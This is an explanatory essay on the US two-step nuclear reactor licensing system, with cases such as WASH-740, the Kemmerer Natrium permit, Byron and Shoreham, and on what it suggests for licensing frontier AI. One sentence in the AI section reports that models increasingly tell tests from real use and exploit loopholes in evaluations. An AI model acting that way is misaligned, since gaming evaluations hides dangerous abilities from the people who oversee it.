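# Two-Step Reactor Licensing, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and the Licensing of Frontier AI

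## What was being licensed, and why did approval come before building?

From the 1950s the United States government licensed nuclear power reactors in two steps. A company first needed a construction permit to build a reactor, then an operating license to load fuel and run it. A committee of outside experts advised the regulator, and the process included public hearings. People who want governments to approve the most capable AI models before companies train or release them have treated this system as a possible template. Much of the system follows from reactor physics.

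### Why a reactor stays dangerous after shutdown

The core of a power reactor holds uranium fuel. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which split more atoms. This chain reaction produces heat that boils water, and the steam turns a turbine and generator much as it would in a coal plant. Operators regulate the reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Pushing the rods all the way in stops the chain reaction very quickly.

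Shutting down a reactor does not stop the heat. Each split atom leaves behind two smaller ones, called fission products, and many of these are radioactive. They keep decaying whatever the operators do, and this produces more heat, called decay heat. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, puts it at 6 to 7 percent of full power just after shutdown and below 1 percent within a day. In a large plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1 percent is still 30 megawatts, which the cooling system has to keep carrying away. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and can release its fission products, as happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

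Early reactor builders had two ways to protect people living nearby: distance and engineered safeguards, meaning equipment that limits an accident. One such safeguard is the emergency core cooling system, a set of pumps, valves and tanks that removes heat from the fuel when normal cooling fails. Another is the containment, an airtight shell around the reactor. The NRC describes the containment walls at a typical boiling-water plant as three to five feet of concrete and steel.

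For years reactor experts trusted the containment to hold even if the core melted. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that experts lost that confidence as plants grew, because a bigger core produces more decay heat and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment to match. In 1967 a government task force conceded that a melted core could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. About half of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but there was no major release of dangerous radiation.

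Approval came before building because a plant's distance from people and its concrete containment are hard to change after construction. A reactor that has never run holds almost no fission products, so a regulator could have waited for the finished plant without exposing the public to much radiation. But if the plant was in a bad place, the regulator would then have had to accept the site or tell the owner to write off the plant.

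The government also wanted reactors soon, so it did not insist on a finished design before construction began. Officials asked only for "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at its site without undue risk, and left open questions to be settled during construction. According to Walker and Wellock, officials recognized that the wisdom of this was debatable but saw no alternative, because much about the technology was unsettled and they wanted it developed quickly.

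### A promoter that also regulated

These officials worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, or AEC, a five-member body that Congress created in 1946 to run the government's monopoly on atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the monopoly and opened reactors to private companies. The pressing motive was Washington's fear of losing a race for prestige to the Soviet Union, and even to Britain. Nobody forecast an immediate need for nuclear plants to supply electricity.

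Congress now required the AEC to keep making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. The job of promoting nuclear power strongly influenced how the AEC protected the public. Utilities hesitated over the cost, so the AEC offered them research in its own laboratories and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. In 1956, members of Congress who thought this approach too slow tried to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and narrowly lost. Under this pressure, the AEC badly needed private companies to agree to build reactors. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

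Walker and Wellock argue, persuasively on their evidence, that AEC officials found it easier to assume that safety questions would work themselves out than to assume that anyone would build reactors. They do not accuse the AEC of ignoring safety.

Congress saw the conflict early. In 1957 its oversight committee's staff studied whether to split the agency and advised against doing so yet, mainly because there were too few qualified people for a separate regulator. A 1974 law split the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, took over regulation and opened on January 19, 1975. The rest of the AEC went to a new research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025).

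Three other bodies come up repeatedly in the history of licensing. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the AEC for Congress. Its members came from both chambers, and its chair alternated between the House and Senate with each new Congress. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," and the rest of Congress mostly deferred to it.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (the Committee) is a panel of outside experts, part-time in the early years, who review reactor applications and advise the regulator. The AEC set up its forerunner in 1947, and Congress wrote the Committee into law in 1957.

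Finally, licensing boards conduct hearings. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* (2020) describes a board as a lawyer, who serves as chair, and two members with technical qualifications. The commissioners kept the power to review a board's decisions.

### The accident the AEC imagined

The best-known official description of a possible reactor disaster came out of a debate about insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million in coverage per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but the manufacturers still thought it was too little. Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee in 1957 that without a government scheme his company would stop work on the Dresden plant, then under construction in Illinois.

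Senator Clinton Anderson had already asked the AEC, in July 1956, to estimate the damage a runaway reactor could do. The AEC gave the work to its Brookhaven laboratory and published the study in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*. It soon became known by its document number, WASH-740. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, follows the study step by step.

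The Brookhaven team imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough to generate 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. It had a containment building and a site boundary 2,000 feet away, and stood beside a large body of water about thirty miles from a major city. The team assumed it had run for 180 days, long enough for the fission products to build up almost fully, and considered three hypothetical accidents.

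| What escapes | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| All fission products leave the core, none leaves the containment | None likely | None likely |
| The gases and iodine reach the open air, with 1 percent of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| Half of all the fission products reach the open air | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

The ranges are wide because the team calculated the effects of the two releases for four kinds of weather and two particle sizes. In the worst accident, property damage ranged from $500,000 to about $7 billion. Where the team was unsure, it chose pessimistic values, though it added that a worse combination of circumstances was imaginable.

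The study had no reliable estimate of how likely such accidents were. Some of the experts the team approached thought the odds were impossible to compute, and others feared that a number would suggest more confidence than they had. The few who would guess put the chance of the worst accident between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, a 10,000-fold range. The study described these figures as having "no demonstrable basis in fact."

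The team still used these guesses to calculate the risk. With the most pessimistic guess and a hundred reactors, there would be one such accident every thousand years. If each killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year, giving each person in the American population of the day about one chance in fifty million of dying this way each year. The chance of dying in a car accident was about one in five thousand. The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison depends entirely on the initial guess, and it treats a rare event that might kill thousands at once as a few deaths every year.

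Congress passed the insurance scheme that August, adding $500 million of government cover to the private policies. Anderson picked that figure rather arbitrarily, and it fell far short of the $7 billion. The public remembered the casualties but not the odds. Time magazine later judged that the example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives much higher figures for a 1965 update, 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full-scale calculation of the probabilities.

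### How an AI model comes into being

An AI developer ultimately builds a file. A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units, and the file stores the strengths of the connections between them as numbers called weights. A computer sets these numbers automatically, adjusting them little by little as the model processes examples. This process is called a training run.

A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. The first, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material or with rewards for good answers. Fine-tuning needs much less computing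 power and can change the model's behavior considerably.

Once the weights exist, the developer decides who may use them. In a public release, the company usually keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model through a website or a software connection. With open weights, anyone can download the weights and run or fine-tune the model elsewhere.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also count publicly available models that staff use for privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining the company's core systems. The practice is already substantial. Anthropic reported that its staff used the Mythos Preview model widely while it was still in development, and that those using it were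 on average four times as productive.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in elementary operations, above which a law treats a model differently. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets one at 10^26. A threshold is convenient because a developer can work out the number before training starts. But it is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is getting rougher because, as Bengio and colleagues find, improvements increasingly come from work after pre-training and from extra computing power when the model is used.

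Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such tests have since become harder to trust because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. A dangerous ability can therefore go unnoticed before release.

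### Why people compare the two

In both nuclear power and frontier AI, private companies put up much of the money and want to move quickly, while people outside those companies bear part of the risk. The government's position differs, though, because the AEC was trying to persuade reluctant utilities to enter a business that promised no quick profit, and AI developers need no persuading.

Both cases also involve the fear of a large accident whose probability nobody can estimate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The AEC was in much the same position in 1957. But the Brookhaven team could trace how an accident would cause casualties, from the amount of iodine released on a given night to the number of people it would reach. Evidence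 about AI risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, and a feared AI accident may not be tied to any physical site.

The third reason is that the regulator depends on the applicant for its knowledge. When the NRC reviews a standard reactor design for certification, it works primarily from information the applicant submits. This part of the comparison is weaker for the 1950s, because the AEC had its own reactors and laboratories, and in 1953 companies complained to Congress that secrecy kept them from the data. Neither side had experience with large plants. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering plants of around 1,000 megawatts, when nobody had run one larger than about 200.

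In AI, the companies hold most of the knowledge, and outsiders see least of internal deployment. SB 53 requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of their internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither that law nor the European code of practice for general-purpose models specifies what information developers must disclose about internal deployments.

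## How does a reactor get from application to full power in two steps?

A company that takes the two-step route applies to the NRC twice, several years apart. It first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes a design its engineers are still working on. Once it has built the plant, it describes it in a final safety analysis report, which it submits for the operating license. Companies can now seek a combined license instead, but every American nuclear plant running in 2020 had gone through both steps, according to the NRC.

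Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 in Wyoming has recently completed the first step. Its developer, TerraPower, holds the construction permit through a subsidiary. The plant's Natrium reactor uses liquid sodium instead of water to carry heat away from the core. Sodium boils at such a high temperature that the coolant can stay close to atmospheric pressure, so little pressure would push it out through a leak. But sodium burns in air and reacts with water and concrete. The sodium heats molten salt, which the plant stores in tanks and uses to make steam. The plant should produce 345 megawatts of electricity, and up to 500 for short periods.

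### What the law requires

Three sections of the Atomic Energy Act govern the process. Under section 182, an application must contain whatever information the Commission needs to find that the plant will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public." Congress did not define adequate protection or attach a number to it. Section 182 also requires the Committee to review every application for a construction permit or operating license and report on it publicly.

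Under Section 185, an acceptable applicant first receives a construction permit that states the earliest and latest dates for finishing the plant. After construction, the applicant brings its application up to date. The Commission must then grant a license if it finds that the plant has been built and will operate in line with the application, the Act and the NRC's rules, unless someone shows good cause not to.

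Section 189 requires a hearing on every construction permit for a commercial reactor. For an operating license, the NRC has to hold one only if a person with a stake in the outcome asks for it.

These sections don't specify how complete a design must be before construction starts. The AEC decided that its final safety findings could wait for the operating license, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1961. The NRC's regulations still work this way. The tests for a construction permit are in 10 CFR 50.35 (section 50.35 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), and the tests for operation are in 10 CFR 50.57. The NRC judged Kemmerer by these tests in March 2026. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules, as Patel reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

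### Before the review starts

Companies usually talk to the NRC long before they apply. The NRC's *Pre-application Process* describes the usual stages. A company may send a letter of intent and introduce its project at a public meeting. It can submit white papers to get staff feedback on difficult points. For a single critical technical issue, such as how to qualify a new fuel, it can submit a topical report, which the staff formally review. Applicants can then cite the approved report instead of arguing the point again.

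A company can also ask NRC staff to read its drafts and point out gaps. Lutz and White (2024), in *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, recommend doing this about six months before applying. TerraPower requested such a readiness assessment on October 31, 2023, and the staff returned its *Preapplication Readiness Assessment Report for Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1* (2024) on March 19, 2024. TerraPower applied nine days later. Much of the groundwork was still unfinished, so the staff reviewed 13 of TerraPower's topical reports alongside the application.

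The staff then check whether an application contains enough information for a detailed review. They can ask for more or turn the application down. If they accept it, they docket it, entering it in the NRC's public records as a formal case. Docketing starts the review and opens the period for requesting a contested hearing. The staff accepted the Kemmerer application on May 21, 2024, and published the notice on June 4. Nobody petitioned to intervene.

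This early check has become more important as the schedule has tightened. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to speed up licensing, and the staff now work to an 18-month schedule that starts when they accept an application. At a public meeting on June 5, 2026, the Committee's vice chair, Dave Petti, told the commissioners he sometimes worried that staff would be under great pressure to accept a weak application and would then have to repair it on a deadline (NRC, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026). He thought a good regulator has to be able to tell an applicant that its work is not ready.

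### What the NRC must find before construction

The staff run a safety review and an environmental review at the same time. In the safety review, they compare the preliminary report with the NRC's rules. Where the report is incomplete, they audit the company by reading its supporting documents and questioning its engineers. TerraPower answered the audit questions partly by revising its report. The staff finished the Kemmerer environmental statement in October 2025 and the safety evaluation in November, about nine months ahead of their original schedule.

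Under 10 CFR 50.35, the Commission may issue a permit with incomplete technical information if it makes four findings. The NRC *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) addresses each finding for Kemmerer.

| What the Commission must find | The staff's case for Kemmerer |
|---|---|
| The applicant has described the proposed design, including its main engineering criteria, and identified the major safety features | The preliminary report covers these, with additions that TerraPower made after the audit |
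| The remaining information can reasonably wait and will come in the final safety analysis report | TerraPower identified the items it would supply later |
| The applicant has described any safety features that need research, and will carry out a program designed to settle the open questions | TerraPower listed seven research topics |
| There is reasonable assurance that the research will settle those questions by the latest completion date, and that the company can build and run the plant at that site without undue risk | TerraPower expects to finish the research before construction ends, by February 28, 2031 at the latest, and the estimated consequences of accidents meet the siting rules |

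The research topics range from the grapple that moves fuel inside the reactor vessel to the performance of the air cooling system. The least settled topic is the heat exchanger, where hot sodium heats molten salt. If the metal between them fails, the sodium and salt can react. TerraPower intends either to prevent such reactions by design or to show that only a negligible amount of sodium and salt could mix. The heat exchanger was still at the conceptual stage when the staff reviewed the application.

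At this step, reasonable assurance is partly a forecast about research. The NRC needed to be confident that TerraPower would work out by early 2031 how to make the heat exchanger safe, not that it was safe already. It also needed to be confident that the site was suitable for a plant of this kind.

A construction permit does not approve the reactor's design, although under 10 CFR 50.35(b) an applicant can ask the NRC to approve particular features in the permit. TerraPower did not ask, so the staff made no finding that any individual feature was safe. The company remains free to change the design while it builds, but it risks the NRC later rejecting the result.

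An applicant cannot put off settling the site and the principal design criteria, the basic requirements that the plant must meet, such as having reliable ways to shut down the reactor and remove its heat. In June 2026 the Committee's members told the commissioners that some recent applicants had weakened or deleted criteria without a good technical reason. Petti described one company that wanted to depart from the accepted standards for its technology although nobody had ever run a reactor like its own. The staff had disagreed with the Committee about this case. Petti acknowledged that the staff could still refuse later, but the Committee thought it better to settle the matter at the start.

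The Committee's chair, Greg Halnon, said that some companies seemed to design the plant first and then fit the criteria to it. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, replied that this might sometimes be appropriate with new technologies. The Committee has the better argument, at least for first-of-a-kind plants. If the criteria are fitted to an unfinished design, the staff have much less to measure the finished one against.

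### The Committee's letter and the permit

The Committee (ACRS) began its Kemmerer meetings before the staff had finished its review. A subcommittee met TerraPower and the staff on October 8–9 and October 21–23, 2025. The full Committee took up the application on November 5 and sent its letter on November 16. Its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* supported the permit and listed what the operating license review would have to settle.

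Some of those items are central to the safety argument. Designers of earlier sodium reactors had to consider a severe accident in which damaged fuel shifts into a more reactive arrangement and the power surges. TerraPower left this accident out of its design and safety analysis, and plans to show in its second application that the accident is not credible. The company also replaced the traditional low-leakage containment with a series of barriers, starting with the metal cladding around the fuel. These barriers may leak more than earlier containments could, and some of the backup ones lack the highest safety classification. The Committee thought it reasonable to expect TerraPower to justify this at the second step, because the design has other safety advantages over earlier sodium reactors.

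That judgment may well be right, but it fits poorly with the original reason for reviewing reactors before construction, which was that a containment is hard to change later. At Kemmerer, the analysis meant to confirm the barriers will come after much of the building work.

The Committee also pointed to gaps in how TerraPower treated very rare accidents. TerraPower used a method that estimates how often each accident might happen and allows a larger radiation dose for rarer ones. Below a frequency of about one in two million per year, the method sets no dose limit, although the applicant must still check for a "cliff edge," where a slightly worse event would have far worse consequences. The Committee found the preliminary report unclear about how TerraPower would judge these cases. The company promised to evaluate any scenario with a frequency of at least one in ten million per year, and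 any scenario, however rare, that could give a person at the edge of the site more than 1,000 rem over 30 days, which is a lethal dose.

The NRC then held the mandatory hearing on written materials only, and the commissioners asked the staff and the company nine questions in January 2026. On March 4, in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026), they found the staff's review sufficient and authorized the permit. The staff issued it on March 9. The reactor was the first commercial one that the NRC (2026) had approved for construction in nearly a decade.

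### Building under a permit

The NRC's *Construction Permit* gives August 30, 2030, as the earliest completion date and February 28, 2031, as the latest, when the permit expires.

The staff added six special conditions to the permit's standard ones. TerraPower must map the rock exposed by its excavations and tell the NRC when its internal panel meets to approve the safety analysis. Before starting construction, it had to appoint someone sufficiently independent of cost and schedule concerns to run quality assurance, the system of checks and records that shows whether the builders followed the design.

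The other three conditions concern research. TerraPower must report every year on the sodium-salt heat exchanger, and separately on how the plant's materials stand up to heat, chemicals and radiation. By the end of 2026 it must also submit a full assessment of how important components could degrade. The staff described all six conditions as "confirmatory in nature," because the findings for the permit did not depend on the results. The annual reports help the staff spot problems early and decide what to inspect, but a bad result would not by itself cancel the permit.

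NRC inspectors examined TerraPower's quality assurance on March 23–26, 2026, two weeks after the permit (NRC, *Quality Assurance Implementation Inspection Report*, 2026). Construction officially began in April (Nuclear News, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026).

Engineers keep working on the design during construction, so the plant may come to differ from the preliminary report. When the commissioners asked about this at the hearing stage, the staff and TerraPower agreed to consider amending the permit after a consequential change to the principal design criteria, or if TerraPower wanted to lower the safety classification of a piece of equipment. The staff will track other changes through required reports and inspections, and will review the whole final design at the second step.

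### How much now waits for the second step

The AEC accepted unfinished designs in the 1950s because it wanted reactors quickly. At the June 2026 meeting, Committee members told the commissioners that the first application now often contains even less. Petti said that many recent permit applications lacked detailed analyses and compared poorly with the preliminary reports for plants running today. As a result, "the burden shifts to the operating license," particularly for less mature technologies. He expected the first of these operating license reviews to be more intense than the permit reviews, and thought the NRC might need more people to complete them in 18 months.

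This is the judgment of experienced reviewers, and the Committee published no count or side-by-side comparison. Its members also said that quality varied widely and praised some companies' work. But they had reviewed or were reviewing most of the recent permit applications for new designs, including those for Kemmerer and two test reactors in Tennessee. They also had little reason to exaggerate, since much of the meeting was about how the Committee had sped up its work.

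Petti gave an example of how uneven the evidence can be. An established vendor brought the Committee an improved computer code for modeling reactor physics. It had checked the code against 100 or 200 benchmark cases, and every result was within two percent. A company with a new type of reactor then arrived with what Petti counted as "three and a half." Rather than have the NRC turn the second company away for this, Petti wanted the staff to ask how bad the consequences would be if the code were wrong, and whether the design had enough margin to absorb the error. That is a sensible way to apply reasonable assurance, but it only works if the applicant states its margins. For Kemmerer, the Committee had noted that the preliminary report did not discuss the uncertainties or margins in some of its most complex calculations.

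Some documents that companies submit before applying also lack detail. Petti called them "a plan for a plan" and said that the staff had to write a great many limitations and conditions to make up for the missing content. Under newer guidance on what an application should contain, some companies leave detailed accident results in supporting files, which the staff can audit but which are not part of the public record.

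The Committee wants the remaining questions written down. Petti said it was essential for construction permit documents to list the research the company still has to do, because years may pass before the operating license review, and different staff and Committee members may conduct it. The ACRS (2026) had made the same point in a letter that March, calling the staff's practice of documenting all the research needed for the license "noteworthy" and "essential." Halnon said that the staff now seemed to keep deferred items in a database, and that the Committee had asked about it while reviewing the planned Clinch River plant in Tennessee. The Committee was also putting the most important open questions in the body of its own letters, so that future members would find them first.

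The NRC keeps a list of open questions that the company still has to answer, and at Kemmerer the list is long. The risk study behind the permit covered failures inside the plant but did not yet include earthquakes, fires, flooding or high winds. TerraPower also has to show that sodium and air will circulate well enough to cool the reactor without pumps or fans, that nothing will block the long air passages, and that it can detect and control sodium fires.

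*Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that a rule finalized in October lets applicants use analyses and test data from the Departments of Energy and War's reactor demonstration programs as evidence. Petti welcomed such data in June but noted that a safety case covers more than a record of successful operation.

### The second application

As construction advances, the company applies for its operating license. It submits a final safety analysis report, technical specifications that set the limits within which operators must run the plant, and plans for fire protection, security and emergencies. The staff write a second safety evaluation and the Committee sends a second letter.

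Under 10 CFR 50.57, the Commission must then find that:

- construction is substantially complete and matches the permit, the application and the rules;
- the plant will operate in line with the application and the rules;
- there is reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public and will comply with the regulations;
- the applicant has the technical qualifications and, unless it is an electric utility, the money to run the plant;
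- the applicant has the required accident insurance;
- the license will not harm national security or public health and safety.

Reasonable assurance is harder to show at this step than at the first, because a promise of future research is no longer enough. The NRC must base its safety finding on the final design and its completion finding on the plant itself. Construction only has to be "substantially" complete, so the NRC can license a plant with minor construction items outstanding if it adds conditions that keep operation safe until the company finishes them.

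### From first fuel to full power

Once the plant has its license, operators load the fuel. They start the reaction at very low power and measure how strongly the control rods affect it and how it responds to changes in temperature. They compare the results with the predictions in the safety analysis, then raise the power in stages, testing at each one.

The rules treat low-power testing as a separate stage. While a contested hearing is under way, the applicant can ask for permission to test the reactor at up to 1 percent of full power, and for permission to operate it further at less than full power. Another rule allows fuel loading and testing at up to 5 percent before federal officials have judged the emergency plans for the surrounding area.

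A reactor that has run only briefly at low power holds few fission products, so it produces little decay heat after a shutdown. A plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power would have about 200 megawatts of decay heat just after shutting down from that level. From 5 percent power it would have about 10 megawatts at most, and the heat would then fall just as quickly.

For some new designs, these tests also give engineers new safety information. Petti told the commissioners in June that certain safety questions can't be answered until a plant starts up and produces data. The Clinch River reactor, the BWRX-300, for example, relies on natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks without pumps. In its letter on the Clinch River permit, the Committee asked for operating tests to confirm that this flow stays stable, especially at startup and low power.

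The NRC can also license a new design as a prototype if analysis, separate tests and experience cannot demonstrate its safety features in advance. Lutz and White explain that the agency may then impose extra requirements on the plant's site, safety equipment or operation to protect the public and workers during testing.

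## Did deciding in two steps make reactors safer, or only slower and dearer?

Anyone who wants to copy the two-step system for AI needs to know whether the second approval was worth the added cost and delay. Accident records can't settle this, because nearly all American plants were licensed in two steps, leaving no real one-step group for comparison. The evidence comes from a few disputed plants, studies that break down construction costs, and two projects that tried a single license. It suggests that the second step made some companies prove that doubtful work was sound or abandon it, and that most of the delay and overspending had other causes. Rules that changed during construction did add substantially to the cost.

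### Why a second approval might help or hurt

The regulator has far more to examine at the second approval than at the first. Ehrlich (1979), in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a report for the Congressional Budget Office, noted that engineers had designed only 30 to 35 percent of a reactor when the NRC reviewed its construction permit. They designed the rest during construction, so the operating license review was the first chance to judge the complete design, and inspectors could compare it with the actual plant.

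The years of construction also gave people time to learn. The AEC approved two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California before tests revealed the Hosgri fault two miles away. By early 1979 one reactor was virtually complete and stood idle while the NRC reviewed the earthquake risk again. Ehrlich reasonably used the case to argue for studying sites earlier. But people can discover a fault at any time, and the second step made the NRC consider this one before the plant ran.

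The main objection is that a company has already spent most of a plant's cost by the time it asks for an operating license, which could bias the decision. Ehrlich explained that the NRC's environmental analysis weighed a plant's benefits against the cost of finishing it, leaving out what the company had already spent, so a half-built plant looked like a better bargain than the same plant before construction. Regulators had deferred to this early spending despite official warnings that companies did it at their own risk.

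Companies had the opposite worry, that the regulator would not defer enough. Lochbaum (2014) described their problem in *Nuclear Licensing*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry. A company had to win at both steps, while its opponents needed to win only one. Even when a company had no opponents, the NRC could demand additions costing millions of dollars after the company had already invested billions.

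Requirements also kept changing during construction. Regulatory guides described acceptable ways to design and build a plant, and their number rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count cited in Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* The changes often applied to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

The objections are in tension. One is that the second approval adds little safety because the regulator gives way once a company has spent so much money. The other is that a company can lose everything at the end, which can happen only if the regulator holds firm.

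### What happened at the second step

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses while it worked out what had gone wrong. Four months earlier, by Ehrlich's count, 70 reactors had been running in the United States and 90 were under construction, 32 of them in final regulatory review. In February 1980 the NRC began letting companies load fuel and test at low power again, starting with Sequoyah in Tennessee. That August it issued the first full-power license since the accident, to North Anna 2 in Virginia.

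The pause delayed expensive plants but put nobody in danger, because the waiting reactors had not yet run. The NRC didn't need a second licensing decision to impose the lessons of the accident, since it also ordered changes at reactors that were already running. But the second decision let it add requirements more safely, before a reactor started.

Byron, in Illinois, came closer to an outright refusal. On January 13, 1984, a licensing board denied Commonwealth Edison an operating license, the first board to do so, because it lacked confidence in the contractors' quality checks on their own work. The objectors included the League of Women Voters of Rockford, a nearby city. In May an appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, including the results of the company's re-inspection of its contractors' work. In October the licensing board accepted that evidence, and the NRC issued a low-power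 license at the end of the month. The reactor entered commercial service in 1985.

The re-inspection turned up nothing bad enough to keep Byron closed. Supporters of the two steps can rightly say that it gave the public proof of sound work in place of the company's assurance. Critics are also right that the plant was fit to run all along, and that its owner spent nine months not knowing whether it could use an investment of billions of dollars. But the company could have avoided the trouble by keeping better control of its contractors.

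Zimmer, near Cincinnati, had worse problems. Ehrlich's report mentions it only as a plant that had waited for parts such as bolts and rods. In November 1982, when its owners considered it about 97 percent complete, the NRC halted all safety-related construction because of quality assurance failures. The original estimate had been about $240 million, but the owners had spent around $1.7 billion, and a 1983 review found that finishing the plant could bring the total to as much as $3.5 billion. In January 1984, a week after the Byron decision, they chose to convert the plant to coal.

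The NRC never ruled on Zimmer's operating license. It stopped work under the construction permit, so a regulator can evidently act between the two approvals. But the demand for proof that the plant matched its design had force because the owners knew they could not run the plant without the second approval. Their records were too poor to provide that proof cheaply.

Shoreham, on Long Island, is the usual example of a plant that opponents stopped at the last moment. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced it in April 1966 at a cost of roughly $65 million, according to News 12. The company then enlarged the planned reactor from 540 to 820 megawatts, which raised the price to $217 million. Construction began in 1973, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *U.S. anti-nuclear activists and community members force closure of Shoreham*. By 1979 the expected cost was $1.5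 billion, and the final cost was close to $5.5 billion.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required emergency plans for the area around each plant. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could evacuate that part of Long Island safely, and Governor Mario Cuomo's administration also refused to take part in planning. The NRC let LILCO test the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power from 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reports that in May 1988 the company agreed to give up the plant for $1 and pay more than $400 million to decommission it, in return for guaranteed rate increases of 5 percent a year for the next three years. Time noted that LILCO's customers would thus pay part of the $2.5 billion the company still owed for construction. A revised agreement followed in February 1989, and two months later the NRC granted a full-power license that LILCO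 had already agreed not to use.

The federal regulator approved Shoreham at both steps. The county and the state stopped it, using a requirement that did not exist when LILCO started building. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* attributes some of the delay to changing rules but gives organized opposition a larger role. Either way, the case is a strong argument for settling the site and the emergency plan before construction, when a defeat would have cost LILCO millions instead of billions. It is weak evidence against a second technical review, because the plant passed that review.

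### How much of the delay and cost came from licensing?

Contested plants are not typical. To find out what usually held reactors up, Ehrlich defined delay as the difference between a project's target date and its actual or later expected date. He then asked whether the project had been waiting for workers, materials, money, management decisions or government approval. He studied licensing using NRC records of 24 projects that had received construction permits in the mid-1970s. For construction, he tracked how far owners had pushed back the fuel-loading date at 84 reactors under construction in August 1977.

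The permits came an average of 10 months later than the NRC's 21-month target. Safety and environmental questions, such as the reliability of emergency cooling and the geology of the site, added about six months. Public participation also added about six months, and the two delays overlapped. During construction, the average delay was already 26 months.

| Cause of delay during construction | Average months per reactor | Share of all delay |
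|---|---|---|
| Owner reconsidered whether it needed the power | 7.1 | 27% |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| Government, including courts and state referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Project management | 4.7 | 18% |
| Labor and materials | 2.0 | 8% |
| Unexplained | 2.3 | 9% |

The NRC's own actions caused only about two of the 26 months. Ehrlich concluded that legislation could address about a third of the combined delay in licensing and construction. He expected merging the two approvals to save almost no time. Operating license hearings rarely held up a plant, because the NRC usually timed its review to end when construction did. A single application would also need a much more complete design at the start, and preparing that design could use up whatever time the merger saved.

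The method's weakness is that it measures delay against a target, so a three-year review that ends on schedule counts as no delay. Reviews had lengthened from an average of 10 months for permits issued in 1967 to 39 months for those issued in 1977. *The Department of Energy's Nuclear Powerplant Siting and Licensing Bill* (1978), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, attributed four of the 10 to 12 years it took to plan, license and build a plant to NRC licensing. That is a large share, but well short of the "overwhelming majority" that the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)* blamed on regulation in the same debate.

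Ehrlich also had to judge motives, and he acknowledged that some financial problems might reflect uncertainty about regulation and that one delay could hide another. His report is dated March 1979, the month of the Three Mile Island accident, so it doesn't cover what followed.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus studied costs over a longer period. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, they gathered figures for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide. They used overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. Costs rose much more sharply in the United States than elsewhere, and fell in South Korea. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

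Pielke reports their most striking American result, that reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. He attributes this to the NRC's new demands. They surely account for some of it, because interest cannot explain a rise in overnight cost. But the comparison is biased against the later plants. Of the reactors started in any given year, the trouble-free ones were more likely to be finished by March 1979, so the unfinished ones would have looked worse even without an accident. Costs were also rising before the accident. The Cato Institute puts the rise at 190 percent among the 48 reactors started from 1967 on and finished before it.

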